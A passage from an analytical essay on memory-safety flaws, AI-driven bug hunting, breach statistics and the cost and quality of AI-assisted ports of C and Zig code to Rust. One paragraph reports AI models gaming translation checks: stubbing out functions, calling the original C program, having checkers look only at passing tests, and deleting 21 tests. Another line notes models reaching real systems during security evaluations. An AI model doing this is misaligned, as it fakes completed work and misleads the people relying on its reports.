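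Overlap only helps if defenders search for bugs. Another commenter there expected users of small projects written in memory-unsafe languages to have "a bad time", because many of those projects won't run the tools before attackers do. Human attackers used to ignore such software because it wasn't worth their time.

### New code refills the stock

So far the model treats N as a fixed number that only goes down, but most programs keep changing. Suppose developers add g new flaws each month, and defenders find and fix a fraction d of the existing ones. The stock stops changing when the two balance, at g = d × N, so it settles at:

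N = g / d

If a program gains ten new flaws a month and defenders fix 5% of the existing flaws each month, the total settles at 200. If better tools raise the monthly share fixed to 20%, it settles at 50. If developers also catch eight of every ten new flaws before release, it settles at ten. The total never reaches zero as long as new flaws keep arriving, and it starts growing again if defenders cut back their search.

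Ozment and Schechter studied 140 flaws in OpenBSD, 53 of which came from code added or changed after the study period began. One early update had about 33 reported flaws per million new or altered lines, compared with 8.6 for the original code. That update added encryption software, which bug hunters tend to examine closely, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Later updates mostly had lower rates, but people had also had less time to examine them. Shi and colleagues studied a much longer record and found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did.

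Flaws are easiest to deal with before users have the code, because attackers have nothing to exploit yet and no patch has to be distributed. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* recommends paying bug hunters to focus more on development releases. In the LWN discussion, one reader proposed giving new kernel code the same AI scrutiny as old code before developers accept it. Otherwise, the flood of reports could continue indefinitely.

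### Can defenders run out of bugs to fix?

The kernel list member suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, so the flood of reports could be clearing a long backlog. If so, a few unpleasant years would lead to much better software. The OpenBSD data support this view, since reports of old flaws fell even when only humans were looking for them. Further support comes from Firefox's technology chief, who believed AI had found nothing in Firefox that an elite human couldn't have found. If AI is only finding familiar kinds of flaws faster, it may be working through a finite supply.

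The opposing view is that a period with few new findings may reflect the searcher's limits more than the quality of the code. Rescorla pointed out that OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, still had flaws from its original source code after its developers had audited it. When a model stops finding flaws, it may have found only the ones it is capable of finding, and a later model could well find many more.

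These views can both be right about different software. A small library that rarely changes can contain only a limited number of flaws, and each scan by a stronger model leaves fewer. A browser or an operating-system kernel gets new code every day, so its defenders can hope to keep the number of flaws low but not to reach zero. A useful test for either would be to scan unchanged code repeatedly with one model until it finds almost nothing, and then scan it with the next model. If the new model also finds very little, defenders have some reason to think the flaws are running out. If it finds dozens of serious flaws, attackers with that model could have found them too.

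## How much harm comes from memory-safety bugs?

Moving to memory-safe code removes one kind of flaw, so its value depends on how much harm those flaws cause. Advocates often say that about 70% of vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs, a figure that comes from counts in only a few large programs written mostly in C and C++. The share also varies widely depending on whether one counts all reported flaws, severe flaws, flaws that attackers have used, or actual break-ins.

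### Where the 70% figure comes from

Microsoft's security team has assessed every vulnerability reported in the company's products since 2004. According to Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019), about 70% of the flaws that the company fixes and gives a CVE (an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities) come from memory errors in C and C++ code. Slashdot's *Chromium Project Finds 70% of Its Serious Security Bugs Are Memory Safety*, quoting the news site ZDNet, adds that the share had stayed near 70% for 12 years. It stayed there despite intensive code review, training and automated code analysis.

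The second count, Chromium's *Memory safety* from May 2020, covers 912 bugs found since 2015 in the version of the browser that most people use. Around 70% were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free bugs. Unlike Microsoft's count, this one includes only bugs of high or critical severity.

Neither count describes software in general. An online shop written in Java or Python can have plenty of vulnerabilities, but few will be memory errors in its own code because the language prevents most of those. Both counts also include only known flaws, and memory errors are probably overrepresented among those because fuzzers and sanitizers mostly miss logic bugs.

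### What happened on Android

Android, Google's phone operating system, has a large C and C++ codebase. In about 2019, the Android team began to favor memory-safe languages for new code, at first Java and Kotlin and later Rust as well. The team left most of the old C and C++ in place.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of reported flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% |

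The 2019 and 2022 counts come from Google (2022) and are based on the flaws listed in Android's security bulletins. Google (2024) projected the last count from 27 flaws recorded by September. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that in 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time.

Most of the improvement is real, because the number of memory-safety flaws fell by 84% between 2019 and 2024. But their share of all flaws also fell partly because people reported more flaws of other kinds. Dividing the number of memory-safety flaws by their share gives a total of about 293 flaws in 2019 and 236 in 2022, so the other flaws roughly doubled, from 70 to 151.

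### Why flaws thin out with age

It may seem odd that the number fell so far when most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google explains that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, a pattern that Alexopoulos and colleagues also found in a large 2022 study of open-source software. As code gets older, people find and fix its flaws. If flaws last L years on average and developers add no new ones, the fraction left after t years is:

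e^(−t/L)

If flaws decay exponentially with an average lifetime of 2.5 years, 14% remain after five years, so the code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than when it was new. Google gives this 7.4 ratio for Android and Chromium. The lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured give a ratio of 3.4, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about 4.1 years. Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD data are roughly consistent with that longer average, since a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years implies an average of at least 3.75 years under exponential decay.

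In the earlier model, where the stock of flaws settles at g / d, writing new code in a safe language brings g close to zero for memory errors. Defenders keep fixing old flaws at the same rate, so the stock shrinks. Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to switch languages. In the simulation, the number of memory-safety flaws dropped even while the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

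The age of the code can't explain the whole decline on Android, though. If developers had added no memory errors after 2019, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to between 67 and 107 by 2022, depending on which lifetime one uses. The actual count was 85, even though developers were still adding a lot of C++ in those years. In the code that Google writes for Android, net growth in Rust did not overtake net growth in C++ until 2025.

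Something besides the switch of languages must have helped. Google had also put hardened memory allocators and error detectors on phones and expanded its fuzzing. It argues that these tools can't account for the change by themselves, because other projects adopted them without seeing a similar shift. But it calls the switch "a major factor", not the only one, which seems right.

### How much safer is the Rust code?

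Vander Stoep, who works on Android, compares the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines in Android's Rust code with the number in its C and C++. Google has found one in about 5 million lines of Rust, a buffer overflow that it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical data for C and C++ show about 1,000 per million, which is 5,000 times as many. Google rounds this down to "more than 1000x".

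The comparison favors Rust in two ways. First, people have had many years to find flaws in the C and C++ code, but less time with the Rust code, much of which is new. Second, in 2022 Google gave a similar density for "many" of its C and C++ components, with media, Bluetooth and near-field communication as examples. These parts handle data from outside the phone, so they may well be worse than average. It would be fairer to compare new Rust with new C++ that does similar work.

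But the gap is too large for these problems to close. If the Rust code contained another 49 undiscovered flaws, its flaw density would still be 100 times lower than the historical density for C and C++. Even the unsafe parts of the Rust code seem to have fewer flaws. They make up about 4% of the code, or 200,000 lines, which would contain about 200 flaws at the C and C++ density.

The switch doesn't seem to have slowed Android's developers either. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers also had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These figures are for code written in Rust from the start and don't cover translating existing code, which is more expensive.

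### Is old code worth rewriting?

Google concluded that it did not need to rewrite all its old code, and has focused on making Rust work smoothly with existing C++ so that developers can add safe components to old programs. The aging curve supports this choice. If a new component had 74 undiscovered flaws, a similar five-year-old one would have about 10, so rewriting the old one would remove far fewer flaws for the same effort.

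However, the curve is based only on flaws that people found. An old program could contain many flaws that human researchers and fuzzers were unlikely to find, and these would hardly show up in the data. AI is now finding some of them, including the 20-year-old bug in Firefox. If there are many more, old code is less safe than its record suggests, and rewriting it is worth more than Google's 2024 analysis implies.

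Code's exposure to attackers matters as well as its age. A video decoder that opens files from strangers is a better target than an equally old settings menu. Google has replaced some old code in exposed places. For example, Chromium now uses Rust parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON. It is probably best to stop adding C and C++ where possible, then rewrite old components, starting with those that handle untrusted data. How much old code to rewrite depends mostly on the cost of translating it.

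### Reported flaws, severe flaws and exploited flaws

Memory errors make up a much larger share of the dangerous flaws than of all flaws. In 2022 they were already a minority of the flaws in Android's bulletins, but Google found that they still dominated the worst categories:

| Android flaws | Memory-safety share |
|---|---|
| All in the bulletins, 2022 | 36% |
| Critical severity, 2022 | 86% |
| Remotely exploitable, 2022 | 89% |
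| Known to have been exploited, "past few years" | 78% |

Google's explanation is that memory errors are more versatile. A flaw that bypasses a permission check usually exposes one kind of information, and the attacker generally needs to be running code on the phone already. A memory error may let an attacker take over a whole process and everything it can access, then use a second flaw to get further.

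The severity figures are partly circular, because the people who rate flaws, including Mozilla's engineers, expect memory errors to be dangerous. Data on exploited flaws avoid this problem and show a similar pattern beyond Android. Google (2024) estimated from an internal analysis that 75% of the CVEs used in zero-day exploits were memory-safety flaws. But such data include only the attacks that somebody noticed, and they reflect the behavior of attackers who can afford zero-days more than that of ordinary criminals.

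### How breaches begin

Most breaches don't start with a software flaw. The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report on breaches, and the 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 of them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, 31% began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. That made exploitation the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. The abuse of stolen passwords and other credentials fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to trick someone into giving access (Security Point Break, 2026).

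If 75% of the exploited vulnerabilities in Verizon's data were memory errors, as in Google's estimate for zero-days, memory errors would have started about 23% of breaches. The real figure is probably much lower, because many intruders use known flaws in websites and business software that are unrelated to memory. But counting breaches gives a stolen customer list the same weight as spyware on a dissident's phone. Memory errors could therefore account for a larger share of the most serious harm than of breaches.

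Many victims could have patched the flaw in time. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon attributes both changes to the growing number of vulnerabilities. Its data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI bug hunting.

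These delays are a reason to favor memory-safe code over finding more bugs. Organizations already can't keep up with patches, and finding more bugs adds to the backlog, while memory-safe code needs fewer urgent patches once it is installed. Neither approach stops an attacker who calls an administrator and tricks them into giving up a password.

### What AI-assisted attackers have used

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24, 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were using security-testing software with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks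 it had seen.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) gives the security company CrowdStrike's account of an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina. The attacker named the target and told an AI model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, in which a program runs text from a user as part of a database command. Programmers can introduce this flaw in any language, including memory-safe languages such as Rust.

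AI models have taken similar shortcuts in tests. In the summer of 2026, models from four leading companies reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

The NCSC's finding suggests that most of these attackers didn't need undiscovered memory errors, though some of the known flaws that victims had failed to patch may have been memory errors. For a typical hospital or local council, installing patches and protecting passwords will probably help more this year than a new program to hunt for bugs or rewrite code. Those programs matter more for the companies and volunteers who write the software that others install.

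The finding may not hold for long. The attacks the NCSC described were easy to detect, so its evidence could be missing stealthier ones. Cheap open models are also weaker than the best ones. On December 1, a week after its first report, the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. If attackers get models like these and organizations fix their basic weaknesses, undiscovered memory errors will become more important.

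### Has AI bug hunting changed the share?

It isn't yet clear whether memory errors' share of reported flaws has risen or fallen, because the available figures for 2026 are mostly totals. Those totals have jumped. Android's bulletins listed about 20 flaws a month in the four years to 2022, but *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports ten times as many in a single month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month.

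AI could raise the share of memory-safety bugs, because memory errors are the easiest bugs for a model to confirm and old C and C++ code may still contain many of them. It could also lower the share, because models are getting better at finding logic bugs. A change in the share might therefore reflect which bugs the tools can find more than which bugs the software contains.

The number of memory errors could also rise sharply while their share stayed steady. If they made up only 20% of 200 Android fixes in one month, that would be 40, more than Google projected for all of 2024. This would suggest that Android's old code had many more flaws left than the aging curve implied, but it would not mean that switching languages had failed.

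Android's December fixes at least fit the older pattern for severe flaws. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026), a technology blog's summary of the update, lists 85 fixes, including three for flaws that could let an attacker run code without the user doing anything. At least two of those three flaws were memory errors, one in a video decoder.

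## What does it cost to move C and C++ code to Rust?

Rewriting a large program by hand takes years of skilled work. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript outside the browser, in Zig. Like C, Zig leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year to port it to Rust. That is about 11 hours of work per thousand lines, if each engineer works 2,000 hours a year.

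*The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry's 2025 proposal to rewrite open-source software in Rust, budgets $200,000 a year for a Rust engineer, plus 40% for benefits and taxes. At that total of $280,000 a year, porting Bun by hand would have cost $840,000, or $1.57 per line.

Other projects may well cost more. Bradley and Sastry write that Rust experts typically need several person-years to convert even a moderately sized C codebase. If a 50,000-line codebase takes three person-years, the cost is about $17 per line. They also put the work of adding some Rust to the Linux kernel at thousands of engineer-hours and its cost at millions of dollars.

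Rewrites also tend to overrun. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely describes a typical rewrite that a team expects to finish in nine months. Other developers keep adding features to the old program, and the team has to port those too, so the job takes 18 months or more. The alternative is to stop improving the old program for a year, which Sumner says Bun would never have done.

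### Why C is hard to translate

Rust needs information that C code doesn't contain. Suppose a C program has a function that returns the title of a document:

```c
char *get_title(struct doc *d);
```

The caller gets the address of some text, but the declaration doesn't show who must free that memory or how long the text will stay there. The text may be a fresh copy that the caller should free, or it may be part of the document and disappear when the document does. Freeing text that belongs to the document may cause a use-after-free error. C programmers keep track of this through comments, habits and what they remember.

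In Rust, the declaration has to settle the question:

```rust
fn get_title(d: &Doc) -> &str      // borrowed: valid only while d exists
fn get_title(d: &Doc) -> String    // owned: the caller gets its own copy
```

To choose between these, a translator has to read the function's body and probably much of the code that calls it. C code also doesn't always show what kind of data is stored at an address. In one data structure that Intel translated, a field called `hash_table` was a "void pointer", an address with no type, and only a function elsewhere in the program showed what it pointed to. If the translator guesses wrong about a basic data structure, every function that uses it may have to change later.

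### What a rule-based tool produces

C2Rust is a tool that avoids these questions by translating C according to fixed rules. For the `read_name` parser from earlier, its output would look roughly like this:

```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn read_name(msg: *const u8, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let mut name: [u8; 64] = [0; 64];
    let len: usize = *msg.offset(0) as usize;
    memcpy(name.as_mut_ptr() as *mut c_void,
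           msg.offset(1) as *const c_void, len);
    ...
}
```

This is Rust, and it compiles, but it has both of the original flaws. `msg` is still a bare address, and `memcpy` still copies as many bytes as the sender declares. The word `unsafe` at the top allows this. A Rust programmer would write something more like:

```rust
fn read_name(msg: &[u8]) -> Option<&[u8]> {
    let len = *msg.first()? as usize;
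    if len > 64 { return None; }
    msg.get(1..1 + len)
}
```

Here `msg` is a slice, which carries its own length, so Rust can check every access. The function returns `None` if the message is empty, declares a name that is too long, or ends too early. To produce this version from the C, a translator has to infer that `n` is the length of `msg`, which a human reader sees at once but which isn't written anywhere in the C code.

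The same thing happens with real programs. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, ran C2Rust on six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language). Each translation was 2.5 to 4.5 times as long as the original C and declared 1,199 to 7,701 raw pointers (bare addresses like `msg`). Four of the six translations passed all their tests, one failed three of 187, and one failed all of them. C2Rust is therefore good at getting a program into Rust, but most of the security work remains.

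### How AI translates a program

AI models can infer what the programmer meant, so they can do what C2Rust doesn't. Several projects published details in 2026. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes a port of giflib, a C library for reading GIF images. Wang and colleagues built a system called Reboot and used it on six interpreters. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) presents Intel's tool IDEAS, which DARPA funds through its TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust") program. Sumner ported Bun with Claude. The methods differ, but the main steps are similar.

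The work begins with splitting the program into manageable pieces. IDEAS translates one function, data structure or global variable at a time, starting with those that the others depend on. It translates pieces with circular dependencies together, and one such group had 133 pieces. Sumner split Bun into its 1,448 files and ran about 64 copies of Claude at once. Reboot splits programs by feature, because the code for a feature such as exception handling is scattered throughout an interpreter. It reduced the JavaScript interpreter mujs to a version that could only print text, translated that version, and restored the other features in 16 steps.

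The model then translates each piece, usually with a lot of guidance. Sumner spent three hours with Claude on a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust ones, and had Claude work out how long each field in every data structure needs to last. IDEAS follows fixed rules to build each prompt, which includes the full code of closely related functions, the declarations of more distant ones, and examples of how the C program uses the piece. For each data structure, the model also writes a test that converts the C version to Rust and back to check that no information is lost.

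Next, the compiler checks the code and the model repairs the errors. Rust's strictness helps because the compiler reports many ownership mistakes as errors, with clear explanations. IDEAS adds a line to every file that makes the compiler reject unsafe code. In its largest port, no piece failed more than four times in a row before it compiled. At one stage, Bun's code had about 16,000 compiler errors, which 64 copies of Claude could fix in hours.

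Models sometimes pass the checks without translating the code. In the Bun port, Claude at first replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. When Wang and colleagues tried to translate an interpreter for part of the Python language whole, the model called the original C program instead. On the next attempt, the agent managing the work told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. Because models can take such shortcuts, Sumner had two separate copies of Claude review each piece of code in the Bun port, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong.

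Once the code compiles, it has to pass tests. IDEAS wraps each translated piece to let the remaining C code call it, so the whole program can be tested along the way. Bun had an unusually good test suite, with over a million checks on each operating system. The tests were in TypeScript, so Sumner could run them unchanged on the Rust version.

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so it helps to compare the old and new programs on many more inputs. According to 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, Google decoded more than 30 million real GIFs with both versions of giflib and checked that the images were identical. It also fuzzed the two versions for six days with 200 million generated inputs. This exposed two flaws in the original C, including an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced. Outside researchers later reported that flaw, but by then Google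 was already using the Rust version.

People supervise the process and review the result. Google's engineers had to correct mistakes about ownership and lifetimes, especially where the Rust code exchanges data with C programs. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations still need human oversight. Reboot needed less help, with 29 interventions of about five minutes each across all six programs. The user never edited code, but some of their advice was important. In one case, an agent had deleted 21 tests it should have updated.

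### The price per line

Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, describes two AI-written Rust versions of the data-transfer tool curl, neither by curl's own developers. The maker of one reports spending $8,600 to translate 185,000 lines of C. The table compares this port with the others.

| Port | Original code | AI cost | Cost per original line |
|---|---|---|---|
| libgit2 command-line program (IDEAS) | 112,000 lines of C | about $2,500 | 2.3 cents |
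| curl | 185,000 lines of C | $8,600 | 4.6 cents |
| Six interpreters (Reboot) | 71,029 lines of C | $5,837 | 8.2 cents |
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | $165,000 | 31 cents |

The libgit2 figure is Intel's average of 55 cents per piece multiplied by about 4,600 pieces. The Bun figure uses Anthropic's public prices. The million lines sometimes cited for the Bun port are the lines the change added to the project, not the size of the original.

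Even Bun, the most expensive port per line, cost about a fifth of what Sumner estimated for doing it by hand, and took 11 days instead of a year. Sumner has a stake in the result, since Anthropic owns Bun and makes the model, but the finished program is public and Claude Code has used it since June.

The prices are for work finished to different degrees. Every piece of Bun went through two AI reviews, and the result had to pass Bun's entire test suite, while Intel deliberately translated libgit2 without using its tests. It is hard to say how much of the 14-fold price difference comes from this and how much from the models, programs and methods.

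The giflib paper gives no price. At Reboot's rate, 3,000 lines would cost about $250 in AI use, so the engineers' time was almost certainly the larger expense.

### How good are the translations?

A translation that compiles can still be wrong. Intel's translation of libgit2 compiled without any unsafe code, and `git help` worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed at once. One cause was that the code compared two memory addresses instead of the contents stored there. The AI model that translated the code had also left some file-handling functions empty. An engineer fixed these problems with another AI model in eight hours, for $6.50 in AI use. The program then completed the official benchmark script without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on one large project. The repair was cheap for 112,000 lines of code, but these checks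 leave most of the program's behavior untested.

IDEAS does better on small programs with good tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory assembled 80 C projects for TRACTOR, each with 150 to 3,000 lines and a feature that makes memory safety difficult. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73 of the translations passed all their tests, and 75 did when the model received test results while it worked. With GPT-5.4, the same feedback raised the number from 63 to 70.

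Reboot's results show why passing the available tests isn't enough. All six translated interpreters passed every test that the system had access to, but they passed only 75% of the 1,096 tests that Wang and colleagues had written and kept hidden. The best program passed 92% and the worst 62%. Reboot's approach of splitting the work feature by feature made no difference on the visible tests for mujs, which passed all 187 with or without it. But of the 9,853 tests in an official JavaScript suite that the C version passes (out of about 11,725), the translation passed 84% with the approach and 36% without it.

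Reboot used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, so a current model would probably do better. Still, a library that fails a quarter of new tests can't replace the original. The hidden tests took 10 to 20 hours per program to write, which would cost $1,400 to $2,800 at the earlier rate of $280,000 a year. That is more than translating most of the programs with AI cost.

After the port, Bun passed its whole test suite but still had 19 known regressions, or things the port broke. Sumner's team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` drops that code from the version users get, so one necessary step silently disappeared. Another regression showed the benefit of moving to Rust. The port had set a limit too low, which exposed an old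 off-by-one error. Rust stopped the program, where the earlier Mac and Linux versions would have written past the end of an array.

The ports also differ in how much unsafe code they leave. Reboot's translations have none. IDEAS's translated core has none either, but C programs can't call it directly, and the wrappers that let them call it often have to be unsafe. A Rust library that replaces a C library without changes to the programs that use it will therefore usually need some unsafe code in its wrappers.

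Bun has more unsafe code, because Sumner wanted a close copy of the Zig code that the team could clean up later. About 4% of the Rust code is inside unsafe blocks. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counts 13,365 such blocks and estimates that developers could replace about 9,300 with safe code. Many of the rest connect Bun to C and C++ libraries it still uses.

Wang and colleagues tested the security benefit by putting 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs and translating it to Rust. Fourteen disappeared, and four turned into other failures, mostly crashes. Two remained, and both let an attacker exhaust the program's stack memory. None of the 20 could still corrupt memory.

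Moving to Rust does not have to make code slower. Bun became 2% to 5% faster. Google's giflib runs about as fast as before, and Google removed the sandbox around the decoder because it now trusts the code more, which cut some delays. Reboot's Rust interpreters took 16% to 162% longer than the C versions to run their tests, though nobody had tried to optimize the Rust code.

### Could this scale to 100 million lines?

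Bradley and Sastry want to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code by 2030. Their budget is $98 million over five years, or 98 cents per line. Only $5 million of that, or 5 cents per line, is for AI. About $70 million goes to staff, and the rest to grants for maintainers, outside security testing and overheads.

The AI budget looks reasonable. Translating 100 million lines would cost $8 million at Reboot's price and $31 million at Bun's, and the plan could cover the higher figure by raising its budget by a quarter. The staffing looks much less adequate, with only 15 Rust engineers to validate translations. If they did nothing else for five years, each would have to review about 670 lines an hour, which is too fast for careful reading. They would have to rely on automated checks for most of the code and focus on the riskiest parts.

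The proposal estimates that the work would save $2 billion. It assumes that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, and that 0.5% of vulnerabilities lead to an incident costing $4.8 million. The expected cost of one vulnerability is then:

$3,000 + 0.005 × $4,800,000 = $27,000

To save $2 billion, the project would have to remove about 74,000 memory-safety flaws, or 740 per million lines. That is close to the 1,000 per million that Google has historically found in its C and C++ code. But much of the code is old, and five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer flaws than new code, according to the estimates in the previous section. With that adjustment, the savings fall to between $270 million and $590 million. The project would still pay for itself if users adopt the new libraries and the 0.5% and $4.8 million estimates are about right.

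In December 2025, Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, announced on LinkedIn a goal of eliminating all of the company's C and C++ by 2030. Hunt's team aimed for one million lines per engineer per month, which would cost about 2.3 cents per line in salary, plus the cost of the AI. After the post drew attention, Hunt explained that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not using AI to rewrite Windows in Rust. The company also denied any such plan.

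Hunt's rate sounded far-fetched at the time, but five months later Sumner beat it by porting 535,496 lines in 11 days, equivalent to about 1.5 million lines a month. One success doesn't mean that Microsoft could do the same for all its code. Few old programs have all three things that Gergely says the Bun port depended on: a motivated engineer who knew the program very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing whether it would work.

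### What the prices leave out

Most of these prices cover only the AI, and the largest missing cost is probably human review. Bun's Rust version has about 780,000 lines. Reading all of it at 200 lines an hour would take engineers 3,900 hours and cost about $546,000, more than three times the AI bill. Sumner read parts of the code and otherwise checked that the AI reviewers were working properly. That may be good enough for a tool like Bun, where the team can quickly fix a regression, but it would be riskier for software that runs a pacemaker.

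Tests add to the cost of a port. The developers of curl and Bun had spent years writing theirs before anyone attempted one. Bradley and Sastry want to start with libraries that have few maintainers but good test coverage, and there may not be many of those. AI can also help write tests. Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write them for 68 small C libraries, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. On average, the tests exercised 88% of the branches in the code (the points where a program can go one way or another). None of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines, though, and Intel expects larger programs to need a more elaborate method.

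Stenberg's main objection is upkeep. While the AI agents spent a little over three weeks translating curl, its developers fixed about 200 bugs, including a few vulnerabilities, and the Rust version has none of those fixes. It is also almost twice as long as the original, at 340,000 lines. Stenberg acknowledges that the port's makers could translate each new change to curl, about 11 a day, but doubts that they will keep this up for decades. Outsiders who port a library without its maintainers create a second project that somebody has to maintain. The objection applies less when a program's own developers do the port and then drop the old version, as Bun's did.

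Software for some industries, such as aircraft and medical devices, also needs certification. Regulators want evidence of how developers built and tested a program, and developers would have to redo much of that work for a Rust version. None of these ports needed certification, and the Great Refactor budget has no item for it. Some small devices don't support Rust.

Finally, users have to switch to the Rust version. Google could easily replace giflib on its own servers, but switching is harder when thousands of projects depend on an open-source library. Bradley and Sastry set aside about $17 million for staff to help with adoption and for grants to maintainers, more than three times their AI budget.

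It is also unclear how well these prices apply to C++, which makes up most of the code in browsers such as Chrome. Giflib, curl, libgit2 and the six interpreters are written in C. About a fifth of Bun's code was in C++, and the project still relies on large C++ libraries. C++ has features, such as inheritance and templates, that have no exact equivalent in Rust, so translating it could cost considerably more per line.

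## What flaws remain after a move to Rust, and what are the alternatives to a rewrite?

A well-made Rust program can still have vulnerabilities. Some of the best evidence comes from uutils, a Rust rewrite of the GNU core utilities, which are basic Linux commands such as `cp` (copy) and `rm` (delete). Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has used uutils by default since release 25.10. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, paid the security firm Zellic to audit uutils. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reports that the audit found 113 issues, 44 of which received CVE numbers. In the first round, which covered the most security-sensitive commands, Zellic rated seven of the 73 findings critical and 11 high.

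However, the audit found no memory errors in uutils, although it may have missed some. *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, in which the Rust consultancy corrode reviews the 44 CVEs, contrasts this with GNU's C version, whose release notes list at least nine memory errors and related crashes since 2021. GNU's developers have had 40 years to fix the other kinds of flaw, so the Rust version was bound to look worse on those.

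### What the Rust compiler can't check

The largest group of flaws in the audit involved race conditions that arise when a command checks a file and then acts on it in a separate step. Between the two steps, another user may be able to make the file's name point somewhere else, so a privileged command changes the wrong file. Rust's ownership rules can't prevent this because they apply only to the program's own memory. corrode notes that Rust may even make the mistake easier, because its most convenient file functions look up the name afresh each time, while C programmers more often keep using a file they have already opened. Canonical kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04 because of these races.

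Rust's own tools have logic bugs too. The Rust Security Response Team's *Security advisory for Cargo* (2026) describes one in `tar`, a third-party package that Rust's build tool uses to unpack downloaded code. A malicious package could change the permissions on any directory on the user's computer. The team blocked such uploads to Rust's main public registry. It also checked every package published there and found none that exploited the flaw. Translation to Rust can also carry an old flaw into the new program, as it did with two of the 20 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues inserted into the JavaScript interpreter mujs.

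Some flaws appear because the new program behaves differently from the old one. GNU's `kill -1` treats the 1 as a signal number and requires the user to name a process to receive it. The uutils version sent a signal to every process the user could see, so a typing mistake could shut down everything they were running. The uutils version of recursive `chmod`, which changes file permissions, reported only whether the change to the last file had succeeded. A script could therefore continue as if a folder of secrets were protected when half the changes had failed. The uutils developers now run GNU's test suite on their code.

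These developers wrote a new program to match the behavior of an old one. Translating the C source directly might preserve more of these details, but the AI translations in the previous section also failed a quarter of their hidden tests.

Rust programs also call code written in C, and calling it at the wrong time can be dangerous. The worst flaw in the audit was in `chroot`, which confines a program to one part of the file system. The Rust version looked up the user's name after entering that part. The lookup made the system's C library load more code from inside the confined area, so anyone who controlled the files there could run code with full privileges. The uutils developers fixed the flaw by looking up the name first, as GNU's version does.

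Rust programs can cause outages when they panic, which means they stop because something has gone wrong. The Rust version of `sort` panicked if a list of files contained a name that was not valid Unicode, which could halt an overnight job. Cloudflare had a much larger failure in November 2025, when a configuration file grew past a limit in one of its Rust programs. The program panicked, and many websites that depend on Cloudflare returned errors for about three hours.

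Finally, programmers make mistakes in unsafe blocks. The first CVE for Rust code in the Linux kernel, in December 2025, concerned an unsafe block that removed an item from a list. The programmer had assumed that no other thread (a part of the program running at the same time) could touch the item at that moment, but one could, and the resulting memory corruption could crash the kernel.

In *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, Kobzol (2026) warns that CVE counts for Rust and C are not directly comparable because the two communities treat potential memory flaws differently. If safe code can make a Rust library cause a memory error, Rust developers consider the library faulty, even if no real program uses it that way. Many C functions cause memory errors when given a bad address or length, and C developers usually blame the caller. Rust libraries can therefore get CVEs for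 behavior that would count as normal in C.

### Bugs in Rust's own foundations

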